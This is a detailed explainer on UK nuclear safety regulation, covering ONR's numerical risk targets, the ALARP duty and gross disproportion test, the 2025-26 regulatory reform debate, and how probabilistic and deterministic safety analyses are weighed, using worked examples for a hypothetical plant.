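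The case for including such doses depends on the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small. If it is, the 60 deaths are as real as the others, even though nobody could tell them apart from the 15 million or so cancer deaths that would occur in that group anyway. A cut-off would also favour a design that spread the same material more thinly over more people.

Opponents reply that the risk factors come largely from people who received much higher doses, so applying them to a dose of 0.02 mSv is speculative. Analysts can also increase the total almost as much as they like by including more people or more years.

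ONR has not settled whether to count deaths from very low doses. The main text of the 2014 principles says the deaths in Target 9 are expected to come mainly from "very low doses to very large populations". The annex says that analysts should not calculate cancer deaths from trivial individual doses, but does not define "trivial". The 2024 guide refers inspectors to the health authorities for cut-offs and notes that their advice is changing. A result near the BSL or BSO therefore means little unless the dutyholder also shows how many deaths come from each dose range.

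### Treating every large release as 100 deaths

Some reactor vendors have avoided the calculation by assuming that every large release kills more than 100 people and comparing the large release frequency directly with Target 9. On this basis, the example plant's result is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ a year, about a ninth of the BSL but 11 times the BSO. A plant that only just met the typical international target of 10⁻⁶ for large releases would also exceed the BSO, by a factor of ten.

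ONR says the shortcut may be proportionate when the risks are low, or when a design has no site yet and so no local population or weather to model. Otherwise it wants a Level 3 PSA or, for an existing facility without one, an equivalent calculation of the harm to people off the site.

The assumption is cautious only if the definition of a large release includes every release that could kill 100 people. It also hides the benefit of some improvements. A filter that reduced a release's death toll from 1,000 to 200 would not change the result.

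### What a single threshold leaves out

Target 9 fixes only one point on the F-N curve. A site where the only possible serious accident would kill 10,000 people, with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, would just meet the BSL, but that frequency would be ten times the value on the extended HSE line. The BSL is stricter than that line for accidents that kill fewer than 1,000 people and more lenient for larger ones.

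ONR's 2024 guide tells inspectors to judge an accident with 1,000 deaths less acceptable than an equally frequent one with 100. The BSL also limits the frequency of larger accidents, since they cannot be more frequent than all accidents with 100 or more deaths. A site that met the BSO would be below the HSE line for accidents with up to 100,000 deaths.

Deaths from evacuation are a more awkward omission. The Japanese authorities have recorded more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture from the strain of evacuation and displacement after the 2011 disaster. Not all were due to the reactor accident, but they far outnumber the deaths traced to its radiation. The 2014 wording, deaths "from accidents at the site resulting in exposure to ionising radiation", could arguably include them, but the ONR draft refers to deaths "due to exposure to ionising radiation", which excludes them.

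Analysts may nevertheless take credit for the doses that an evacuation prevents. For example, an accident might cause 120 radiation deaths if nobody were evacuated. If an evacuation prevented 40 fatal cancers but killed 50 other people, the analysis would count 80 deaths, although 130 people would have died.

ONR accepts that Target 9 does not directly cover environmental damage or clean-up costs, and describes the number of deaths as a surrogate for them. But abandoning more land and banning more food reduces the number of deaths while increasing these other losses. ONR responded in 2014 that dutyholders must include all societal effects directly attributable to the accident when they show that risks are ALARP. The draft text on Indicator 9 omits that sentence, but draft principle KP.3 addresses the problem by calling for dutyholders to show that they have practically eliminated large releases,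 meaning those that would require protective actions without a limit in time or area. They must show that such a release is physically impossible, or extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence. The principle sets no frequency for "extremely unlikely".

Target 9 applies to each site separately. If ten sites were each at the BSL, the combined frequency of such an accident would be 10⁻⁴ a year, or a 0.6% chance over 60 years. HSE's criterion also applies to one industrial activity at a time. Separate limits are practical because an operator can control the risk from its own site but not the number of other sites. A national limit would have to become stricter for every existing operator each time the government approved a new station.

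## When a risk has been reduced far enough

A plant can meet all of ONR's numerical targets while its owner is breaking the law, because the legal duty to reduce risks has no numerical threshold. The owner must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the words of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Whether the owner has done so depends on what else it could do to reduce the risk, and at what cost.

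### The test in Edwards

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Coal Board argued that supporting the roadway had not been reasonably practicable. The court found against the Board, holding that an employer had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The employer could leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The comparison had to be made as things stood before the accident, so it concerns the chance of harm rather than the harm that followed.

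The test is weighted towards safety, so an employer must still take a measure that would cost slightly more than the harm it is likely to prevent. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), or TAG 005, frames the test as two questions for the dutyholder: what more could it do, and why should it not do so? ONR treats the answer mainly as a reasoned argument, which calculations can support. It does not consider whether a dutyholder can afford a measure, so small and large companies face the same standard. A dutyholder also cannot count costs that would fall on another company's site.

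### Three regions of risk

The Edwards test compares a measure with its cost, but it does not settle whether anyone should have to live with the risk that remains. HSE took up that question in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992), which it wrote after the inspector at the Sizewell B public inquiry had recommended such a document. In 2001 it extended the framework to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The framework has three regions, with these approximate boundaries for a person's annual risk of death:

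| Region | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

For new nuclear power stations, HSE proposed a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public. An unacceptable risk would be too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as mining or offshore fishing. Society is generally willing to live with a tolerable risk in return for some benefit, although the risk is not negligible. Broadly acceptable risks are comparable to those that most people run in daily life.

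ONR treats the ALARP duty as separate from the risk regions, so the duty applies in all of them, although people often assume it applies only in the middle one. The owner of an old waste store may have done everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk, which would receive the highest level of regulatory attention. An owner whose risk is broadly acceptable may still be breaking the law by ignoring a cheap improvement.

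### A cost-benefit case for the example plant

All three generators at the example plant share one fuel supply. Giving the backup generator its own supply would avert about 10⁻⁵ core damage accidents a year, and one in ten of these would cause a large release. Suppose that each large release would do £50 billion of harm, including deaths, evacuation and clean-up, and that the plant will run for another 40 years. Without discounting, the benefit of the fix is:

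10⁻⁶ a year × £50 billion × 40 years = £2 million

If the fix costs £10 million, it costs five times its benefit. Whether that is grossly disproportionate depends on the disproportion factor, which is the multiple of the benefit that the owner must be prepared to spend.

| Large releases averted per year | Benefit over 40 years | Spending limit at a factor of 2 | Spending limit at a factor of 10 |
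|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | £2 million | £4 million | £20 million |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | £8 million | £16 million | £80 million |

With the original frequency, the owner must make the fix at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 2. If the frequency is four times higher, the owner must make it at either factor. An error of that size is quite possible, since the mean frequency of one cut set in the earlier uncertainty example was 4.2 times the median. An analyst who used medians could therefore wrongly conclude that the fix was not worth making. ONR expects sensitivity analysis to support any cost-benefit case.

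Other choices can matter as much as the frequency:

- **Savings to the owner.** Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from its hazardous installations directorate, the owner should subtract its own savings from the cost. If core damage would cost the owner £5 billion in lost plant, averting 10⁻⁵ accidents a year saves it £2 million over 40 years. The net cost of the fix is then £8 million, or four times the benefit.
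- **Outage costs.** The owner may include income lost while it installs the fix, but not income that it would have lost anyway. If £4 million of the £10 million came from an outage already in the schedule, the true cost would be £6 million.
- **Discounting.** At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the benefit shrinks from £2 million to about £1.1 million. The owner would then only just have to make the fix at a factor of 10.
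- **Remaining life.** If the plant had ten years left, the undiscounted benefit would be £500,000, and the owner could refuse the fix even at a factor of 10. ONR may accept such an argument if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away, and the risk is below the basic safety levels (BSLs).

### Where the disproportion factors come from

No court or statute has set a disproportion factor. The figures in ONR's guide come from John Locke, a former director general of HSE, who suggested them at the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and for risks to the public about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher. HSE maintains that the disproportion must always be gross, but does not define "gross". ONR expects the disproportion to be very high for a plant above a BSL.

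At the example plant, the frequency of off-site doses above 1,000 millisieverts (mSv) is almost 90 times lower than the BSL, so the owner could argue for a factor near two. On the numbers alone, it would have a case for keeping the shared fuel supply. ONR would be unlikely to accept this, because it does not allow cost-benefit analysis to justify poor engineering or override relevant good practice.

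Relevant good practice means the measures that normally reduce a risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. It includes approved codes of practice, regulators' guidance, industry standards and well-established unwritten practice. Here the shared supply breaks the design basis rule that no single failure may defeat the safety equipment. An owner who wanted to keep the shared supply would have to show that some other arrangement was at least as safe.

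Relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and does not appear in legislation, as ONR emphasised in a new policy in September 2026. Practice is "good" if it meets the legal duty, even if better practice is available. A dutyholder can choose another approach if it meets the same duty. For a novel design, existing practice may be only a starting point.

Owners must also consider partial measures. Suppose a small separate tank for the backup generator would cost £1 million and remove 80% of the risk from the shared supply. Its benefit would be £1.6 million, so the owner would have to install it even if the law required only a simple balance of costs and benefits. Going from the small tank to the full fix would cost another £9 million and add only £400,000 of benefit. The extra cost would be more than 22 times the extra benefit, a ratio above even the highest of Locke's factors.

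A PSA would show how much each option reduces accident frequency, but the owner also has to weigh other things, such as the added fire risk from more fuel on the site and possible injuries during construction. ONR accepts that the option ranked second in the PSA may be the better choice if the top-ranked one relies on untested technology or would take much longer to install.

### Why a low result does not prove ALARP

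A result below the basic safety objective (BSO) shows that the risk is low, but the owner may still be able to make reasonable improvements. ONR therefore rejects the argument that a risk is ALARP simply because the PSA puts it below the BSO.

The cheap change to the backup generator's starting procedure, mentioned earlier, is an example. It would halve a large release frequency of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is already well below the BSO, and so avert £3,500 of expected harm a year, or £140,000 over 40 years. If the new procedure cost £20,000 to write and teach, the owner would have to adopt it. The owner can use the PSA to value the change, but only after someone has proposed it.

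The reverse is also possible. An owner may stop above the BSO if every further measure would be grossly disproportionate.

### Limits that hide an improvement

Setting an artificial minimum for a failure probability can distort a cost-benefit case as well as importance measures. Suppose the example plant's three generators share the same control software, and the analyst enters a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ because that is the lowest claim allowed for equipment of its class. The best estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The owner could spend £500,000 on further testing and corrections that would reduce the best estimate to 10⁻⁵.

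| | Before | After | Large releases averted per year | Benefit over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with the floor | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | £0 |
| Best estimate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | £800,000 |

With the floor in place, the model shows no benefit from the work, so the owner could claim that any spending would be grossly disproportionate, even though the work is worth more than it costs. A minimum value for common cause failure can have the same effect, for example by hiding the benefit of replacing one of the main diesels with a different make. The rule in ONR's guide against using artificial limits to reject improvements covers both cases.

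The floor is still useful because it stops an owner from claiming on weak evidence that its software almost never fails. Its pessimism is cautious when estimating the size of the risk, but can weaken the case for improving the plant. To judge an improvement, the owner needs best estimates before and after the change, or a sensitivity study if the evidence for them is weak.

### The argument over excessive caution

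In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group led by the economist John Fingleton, published its *Nuclear Regulatory Review*. According to ONR's summary in *Reforming nuclear regulation* (nuclear-news, 2026), the review's central finding was that regulation had come to involve more process than the risks warranted. Safety cases had become longer and more complex, and "a tendency towards caution had taken hold". The taskforce made 47 recommendations, including that the government should clarify which risks are tolerable.

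The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that the nuclear sector's reading of the tolerability framework has drifted towards excessive caution without meaningful gains in safety. Its main example is ONR's figure of 0.02 mSv a year for the public, which it compares with an average dose of 2.6 mSv a year from all sources. The government says the figure leads regulators to impose upgrades that have no health benefits.

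That example is weaker than it looks, because the 0.02 mSv figure is a BSO, not a limit, and the draft principles would raise the equivalent level to 0.1 mSv. The government also intends to keep the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, under which even a small reduction in dose has a small benefit. Suppose an upgrade cut the annual dose to each of 1,000 neighbours from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv. At a 5% risk of death per 1,000 mSv, it would prevent 0.004 deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit over 40 years would be £320,000.

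At a factor of two, the owner could already refuse to spend more than £640,000 on that upgrade. If owners are spending millions on such measures, the Edwards test does not require it. The more likely cause would be how owners and inspectors apply the test, which supports the taskforce's complaint about culture better than its case for changing the law.

The taskforce nevertheless recommended that the legal test should be "what is proportionate", taking account of several aspects of the level of risk, instead of whether a measure is grossly disproportionate. The lawyer Lloyd Nail quotes this proposal in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025). His firm, Burges Salmon, had suggested almost the same test to the taskforce. He also cites a 2011 Supreme Court judgment, *Baker v Quantum*, which called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". ONR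 still bases its guidance on Edwards and later rulings.

If "proportionate" meant that costs must not exceed benefits, an owner could refuse to spend £3 million to avert £2 million of harm. Where a factor of two applies now, the owner must spend it. The change would be larger for high risks, where the owner may now have to spend up to ten times the benefit. But the taskforce's wording would let regulators keep asking for more where the risk is high, so much would depend on the final text. The government has promised a narrower change, a definition of "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. It planned to consult by summer 2026 and settle any changes by the end of the year.

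### ONR's position and its critics

ONR supports the reforms but insists that it will not lower safety standards. In February 2026 it welcomed nine principles for applying ALARP, written jointly by government, regulators and industry. According to ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles*, these call for early discussion, openness to different methods, and effort in proportion to the risk. They also include a warning that cautious assumptions can accumulate in deterministic studies of very unlikely events. If three assumptions each overstated the risk threefold, together they would overstate it 27-fold. The example plant's fix, with a benefit of £2 million, would then appear to be worth £54 million, well above its £10 million cost.

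ONR described the principles as a reminder of good practice it had long followed. If so, they are unlikely to change its decisions much, although they may discourage owners from doing more than ONR expects. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told the Chancellor that ONR could be more agile in enabling projects while remaining "unwavering on safety" (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

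A change to ONR's legal powers may matter more. ONR believes it has no authority to weigh national factors such as defence, decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". The government intends to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth. This could affect what ONR does about a plant whose risks are in doubt, but it would not add those benefits to the owner's ALARP calculation, which covers only matters within the owner's control or influence. According to Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform*, the taskforce also proposed a commission to settle disputes between regulators, with a suggested remit that includes defining acceptable levels of risk.

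In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy*, Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone (2026) object that the taskforce called current practice "overly cautious" without making its evidence easy to check. They also point out that it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and did not compare nuclear power with the alternatives. They argue that ALARP developed as it did because nuclear accidents can have severe and lasting effects, and because experience has often confirmed risks that people at first denied.

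That history is a good reason to demand evidence before relaxing the test, but it does not show that every current precaution is worthwhile. Their point about trade-offs is harder to answer. Fingleton said in the UK government's *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK* that simpler regulation could "maintain or enhance safety standards". This is plausible for cuts to duplicated paperwork, and attention freed from trivial risks could go to serious ones. But if owners may refuse measures they must now take, some of those they refuse would have reduced the risk.

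The barristers' chambers 39 Essex raise a related concern in *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*. British nuclear regulators have traditionally been highly precautionary when judging what is proportionate. If ministers describe that caution as inefficiency, they may change the starting point for those judgements, and therefore how regulators carry out their legal duties.

### The expert panel

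The government also promised an independent panel to examine how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability framework and to define the framework's terms, including what the sector should do about risks below the broadly acceptable boundary. The panel will not review the legal dose limits or the framework itself. Regulators are to consider the panel's advice and add it to their guidance "as appropriate". Ministers have reserved the right to act if the result falls short of what they intended.

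The panel was due to report by June 2026 but apparently had not done so by the end of September, when the clarifications on risk definitions were still overdue. Wangmo reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that only ten of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by then. It is unclear whether the panel has reported since. A separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel, monitors delivery of the reforms under terms of reference in ONR's *Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel*.

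In November 2026 industry leaders and regulators sent the Chancellor their first joint response to the call for reform, on changing the sector's culture, according to nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite* (2026). They warned that without urgent reform the country risked an energy security gap and a weaker defence capability.

Expert definitions may not settle what the public will tolerate. HSE defined tolerability by society's willingness to live with a risk, which a panel of specialists can only estimate. *Nuclear options*, research by the communications firm SEC Newgate, found that only 26% of people would consider a new reactor near them acceptable. The question was about location, not a level of risk, so it cannot show where the boundaries should be.

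## Weighing probabilistic against deterministic arguments

A PSA alone cannot show that a risk is ALARP. Under principle FA.1 of the 2014 edition, fault analysis should comprise suitable and sufficient design basis analysis (DBA), PSA and severe accident analysis "to demonstrate that risks are ALARP". The ONR draft keeps the three analyses but drops the words about ALARP. This probably changes little, because the legal duty remains and the draft still lists supporting an ALARP case as a use of PSA. It is harder to decide what to do when the analyses support different conclusions.

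### What each analysis can reveal

Nuclear designers rely on defence in depth: several independent layers of protection, so that if one fails, the next can compensate. ONR uses five levels: preventing abnormal operation, controlling it, protecting against design basis faults, limiting severe accidents, and responding to a release. DBA concentrates on the second and third levels. Severe accident analysis, the subject of ONR's *Severe Accident Analysis* (2022), informs the last two. A full PSA covers failures at every level.

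| Analysis | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DBA | Whether the safety equipment copes with each fault with a margin to spare, and the limits within which staff must run the plant | How much each weakness adds to the total risk |
| PSA | Which combinations of failures matter most, and how a change alters the total | How much margin the equipment has |
| Severe accident analysis | How melting fuel and the containment would behave, and what could still limit a release | How often such an accident would happen |

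For the example plant, DBA would establish how much cooling water the pumps must deliver and how quickly the diesels must start. A PSA takes these figures as inputs. If the fuel needs 100 litres a second, the model counts 101 as a success and 99 as a failure, although the flows are almost the same. In DBA the analyst has to show that there is no cliff edge, where a small shortfall would make the consequences much worse.

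In its DBA guide, ONR describes the three methods as complementary. It wants a safety case to rest on independent and diverse arguments so that the case doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. If the frequency of a fault is very uncertain, an inspector may base their judgement mainly on its consequences.

### A low risk with an unmet rule

If the owner of the example plant improved the fuel supply shared by all three generators until its estimated failure probability was 10⁻⁵, the core damage frequency would fall from 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. If one core damage accident in ten gave an off-site dose above 1,000 mSv, the frequency of such doses would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, well below the basic safety objective (BSO). But a single failure could still stop every generator, which would break the design basis rule on single failures.

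ONR gives deterministic requirements priority over probabilistic arguments. Meeting the PSA targets does not allow a dutyholder to disregard the requirements of design basis analysis (DBA), in which the analyst must normally assume the worst single failure, however improbable. One reason may be that low failure probabilities are hard to demonstrate. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, whereas a decision that generators share a fuel supply can be checked on a drawing.

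As an exception to the rule, a dutyholder may argue that designing against a particular single failure would be grossly disproportionate if the whole sequence is rarer than 10⁻⁷ a year. If the grid fails once every ten years, the fuel supply would need a failure probability below 10⁻⁶. For an earthquake that cuts the grid once in 10,000 years, a probability of 10⁻⁴ would be enough if the earthquake did not also damage the fuel supply. Inspectors should check that the single failure is as unlikely as claimed. A sound pipe rarely breaks at random, but a pipe may have corroded, or fitters may have left it blocked.

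ONR also closes off some ways of using frequencies to avoid the rules:

- A dutyholder should not split one fault into several rarer ones. Four variants of a fault, each with a frequency of 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, would all fall below the design basis cut-off of 10⁻⁵, although the fault as a whole happens 3 × 10⁻⁵ times a year.
- Several pieces of low-class equipment are unlikely to be a good enough reason to treat a fault as too rare for DBA.
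- A dutyholder should not rely on luck, for example by claiming that a fault does harm only in certain conditions that nobody can check or control.

When a plant falls short of a deterministic requirement, ONR accepts in TAG 116 that a realistic risk estimate can support an ALARP argument or help identify a proportionate improvement, but the plant still needs adequate DBA. Inspectors should also put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigid compliance with every principle. An old plant that does not meet a rule may therefore keep running, but its owner needs more than a low risk estimate to justify this.

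### Rules met, but a high risk

The opposite conflict can arise because DBA considers accident sequences separately. A plant could have 200 sequences that each have a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year and give a dose above 1,000 mSv. Each is below the typical DBA cut-off of 10⁻⁷ a year, so the analyst could leave them all out of the DBA. Their combined frequency would be 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the BSO.

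A dutyholder cannot justify such a risk just by complying with the rules. ONR still expects a dutyholder that leaves a fault out of the DBA to show by other means, such as good engineering practice or PSA, that the risk is ALARP. The dutyholder can also use the PSA to improve the DBA, for instance by identifying single failures that the deterministic analysts should consider.

An inspector should first check that the high figure is realistic. Analysts sometimes reuse cautious DBA calculations in a PSA, and ONR warns that this is hard to spot without seeing the underlying work. In that case, the apparent conflict may come from the DBA assumptions.

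Cautious rules can make a plant less safe. Suppose the example plant's main diesels had to start within ten seconds under a pessimistic cooling calculation, but within a minute under a realistic one. If the wear from rapid starts raised each diesel's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the core damage frequency would rise by about 70%, leaving aside the shared fuel supply. ONR recognises that a design based on conservative analysis may be less appropriate than one informed by realistic analysis.

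### When the best option is hard to build

ONR advises that the option ranked second in a PSA may be the better choice. The reason is easiest to see when installation takes time. The owner of the example plant could take one year to give the backup generator a separate fuel supply, or five years to install a new type of steam-driven pump. The pump needs no electricity and fails with probability 0.09. The plant has 40 years left to run.

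| Option | Core damage frequency once installed, per year | Years to install | Chance of core damage over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-driven pump | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Separate fuel supply | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fuel supply after one year, pump after five | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The pump gives a lower final frequency than the fuel supply, but the plant would run with the original fault for four more years while engineers developed it. On these figures, the pump would take more than 80 years to offset the added risk from that delay. The owner should also consider doing both, since the fuel supply would reduce the risk in the meantime.

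The PSA can account for delay if the analyst adds up the risk over time, but other drawbacks are harder to include. The figure of 0.09 is a guess until somebody has operated such a pump. A complicated system may also be difficult to commission, or may confuse the staff who use it. ONR leaves these matters to engineering judgement and does not give the PSA ranking a fixed weight.

### Short periods of high risk

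An annual average can obscure a month of high risk, as in the earlier example of operation without the backup generator. Draft principle RF.2 covers such periods when they fall outside routine operation. ONR's three examples are unusual work to fix a problem, an ageing facility with reduced safety margins, and decommissioning work such as breaking into a containment.

Under the draft, a dutyholder cannot base its argument solely on an annual average, a short duration or numerical estimates. It has to assess how high the risk is, how long it lasts and who bears it, including any trade-off between workers and the public. It might also strengthen its emergency arrangements temporarily. Inspectors should be wary of a dutyholder that keeps extending the period because it has not finished the work.

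Averaging is especially misleading when the work itself can cause the fault. Suppose staff at the example plant spend eight hours a year working on the grid connection, with the backup generator out of service. Spreading grid failures evenly over the year gives a 9 × 10⁻⁵ chance of one during those eight hours. If the work has a 2% chance of cutting the grid connection, the true figure is more than 200 times higher. Ignoring fuel supply failures, the chance of core damage is then about 3 × 10⁻⁵, whereas averaging gives about 10⁻⁷.

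The DBA and PSA may therefore need different frequencies for the same fault. If an eight-hour job done once a year has a 5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a fault, the PSA should use a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is below the design basis cut-off. But the rate during those eight hours is equivalent to about 5 × 10⁻³ a year. ONR accepts that a DBA may use this higher annualised rate, because its purpose is to show that protection is adequate while the work is under way.

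ONR also distinguishes planned maintenance, which the operating rules may allow for weeks, from urgent repairs that take hours or days. DBA must cover planned maintenance but need not cover every conceivable urgent repair. Where it doesn't, the dutyholder must still control the hazard and make an adequate probabilistic case.

The PSA can sometimes show that it is safer to keep a reactor running than to shut it down, and ONR tells inspectors to consider this possibility. Suppose the backup generator needs a three-day repair, and shutting down the reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disturbing the grid enough to cut the supply. The chance of core damage over the three days is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ if the reactor keeps running, and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ if it shuts down and still needs the same cooling. A rule to shut down whenever protection is weakened would more than double the risk in this case. However,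 a reactor that has been shut down for some time produces less heat and gives staff longer to respond.

### Severe accident analysis as a backstop

Severe accident analysis guards against errors and gaps in the other two analyses. In the draft, ONR also wants it in case an event is more severe than analysts assumed or a safety measure fails in an unpredicted way. ONR defines a severe accident as one that could either give an off-site dose above 100 mSv or move a substantial quantity of radioactive material within the facility and strain the remaining barriers.

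Analysts can start from a damaged plant because many faults lead to the same few damaged states. They study what could happen next, such as a hydrogen explosion, a steam explosion or molten fuel eroding the concrete floor. Designers use the results to choose equipment, and the operator uses them to write accident guidelines. The results also provide the release data for a Level 2 PSA.

ONR normally prefers realistic assumptions in severe accident analysis, because a cautious assumption about one effect can be optimistic about another. For instance, assuming a lot of steam in the containment gives a cautiously high estimate of pressure but an optimistic estimate of the hydrogen risk, because steam makes hydrogen less likely to burn. The models are also uncertain. Even within the single site at Fukushima, the accident developed differently in different reactors.

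ONR also warns that cost-benefit analysis may be of limited use in this area. Suppose a filter costing £20 million would prevent 90% of the harm from a large release at the example plant, and each release would do £50 billion of harm. With a release frequency of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, after the owner has dealt with the shared fuel fault, the filter's benefit over 40 years is about £250,000. If the PSA had missed something and the true frequency were 10⁻⁵ a year, the benefit would be £18 million. Rejecting the filter on the first figure would mean using the PSA to decide whether the plant needs protection against errors in the PSA. ONR therefore gives more weight to good practice at similar plants.

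Severe accident analysis, the backstop, depends partly on the PSA, since analysts may use the PSA to choose which accident states to study. ONR also says inspectors can usually accept the absence of severe accident analysis if satisfied that the risk is low enough, perhaps by comparison with the BSO. The owner of a high-hazard facility should still discuss severe accidents and consider further protection.

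### Practical elimination of large or early releases

Draft principle KP.3 expects the owner of a new plant to achieve the "practical elimination" of large releases, not only to limit the damage from them. It also covers early releases, which would happen before protective action could take effect. The principle applies in full only to new facilities, but owners of existing high-hazard plants should consider it in their periodic reviews.

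The strongest argument is that the sequence is physically impossible. If a reactor contains no materials that produce hydrogen in an accident, hydrogen cannot explode in its containment. The dutyholder still has to support that claim with analysis and, where necessary, experiments. ONR expects such cases to be uncommon.

Otherwise, to show that the sequence is extremely unlikely, the dutyholder needs both a very low frequency and evidence of suitable protection at the first four levels of defence in depth. The reason for asking for both is clear from two designs that each face a fault once in 100 years and have a calculated release frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year:

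| | Three independent layers | One very reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.01 for each layer | 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence | About 300 for each layer | About 3 million |
| Release frequency if one layer or system proves useless | 10⁻⁶ a year | 10⁻² a year |

The designs have the same calculated risk, but the evidence for the first is much easier to obtain and one mistake does far less harm. Its advantage depends on the layers being independent, which the engineering evidence has to establish.

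A sudden rupture of the reactor pressure vessel is a difficult case because it could defeat the other layers of protection before they had time to act. ONR allows the dutyholder to rely on arguments elsewhere in the safety case that the vessel will not fail, and to use the PSA to put the vessel's contribution to the risk in context. This is reasonable where no other protection is possible, but the claim then depends heavily on the quality of one component.

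The dutyholder proposes its own frequency for "extremely unlikely" and defines a large or early release for its design. For example, it could define a large release as a certain percentage of the core's caesium iodide, and an early release as one within a certain number of hours. Inspectors can compare the proposal with Targets 8 and 9 and with practice abroad.

### Numerical bounds in the United States

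American regulators give numbers a more explicit role in decisions about plant changes. The main guide is NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, known as RG 1.174. The NRC issued Revision 3 in January 2018, and it was still the latest revision on the NRC's list of guides in April 2026. It applies when the owner of a reactor asks to change the basis on which the NRC licensed it. The bounds are as follows:

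| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year | NRC's usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Will consider the change |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Will consider it if the plant's totals are below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ respectively |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Will not normally consider it |

A change that meets the bounds must also comply with the regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption, and it must preserve defence in depth and sufficient safety margins. The owner then has to monitor the effects.

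Suppose the example plant had separate fuel supplies and its owner wanted to save money by merging them. The core damage frequency would rise by 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year. If one core damage accident in ten caused a large early release, the large early release frequency would rise by 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Both increases are just inside the bounds, but the NRC would still have good reason to refuse, because a single failure could then disable every generator.

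The British and American approaches differ more over changes that leave the layers of protection in place. In the earlier example of less frequent generator tests, the core damage frequency rose sevenfold, from 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but the increase is within the American bounds. ONR has no equivalent allowance. A British owner would have to show either that keeping the old schedule was not reasonably practicable or that the change had safety benefits that offset the added risk.

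The American bounds make decisions more predictable, but they allow a very safe plant to become several times less safe. The NRC's later guide for newer designs, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), endorses an industry method for evaluating changes to plants described in their safety analysis reports.

### How much weight the numbers should carry

Those who want ONR to rely more on numbers can point out that cautious assumptions accumulate. If an analyst gives four independent inputs values that are worse than reality 95% of the time, the chance that all four are that bad at once is about six in a million. If these conditions must also coincide with a grid failure, which happens once every ten years, the combination is expected once in 1.6 million years. Some DBA studies even combine pressures and temperatures that could not occur together. Money spent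 on such cases might do more good elsewhere, and a PSA can help to show where.

The draft partly addresses this concern. Under SC.7, dutyholders may need to consider whether the combined caution in a safety case is still appropriate. Under DBA.4, they can relax their assumptions for rarer sequences, moving towards best estimates as the frequency approaches 10⁻⁷ a year.

The argument for relying less on numbers is that they look more exact than they are, and that an analyst can adjust them to meet a target. The example plant, with its shared fuel supply, has a frequency of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ a year for doses above 1,000 mSv, just above the BSO. Reducing the grid failure rate, the fuel failure probability and the share of accidents that cause a large release by 5% each would bring it down to 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, below the BSO. Nobody knows any of those inputs to within 5%, so a reviewer would struggle to prove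 the changes wrong. An analyst would find it harder to dismiss a deterministic objection to the shared fuel tank.

Deterministic analysis also depends on frequency estimates. If a dutyholder lowers a fault's estimated frequency from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the fault can fall outside the design basis. ONR therefore wants inspectors to look closely at faults near such boundaries, where a small change in one assumption should not lead to a different design. It is sensible to use numerical estimates to compare options and find weak points, since errors common to both sides of a comparison often cancel. Decisions that depend on the absolute value need more caution.

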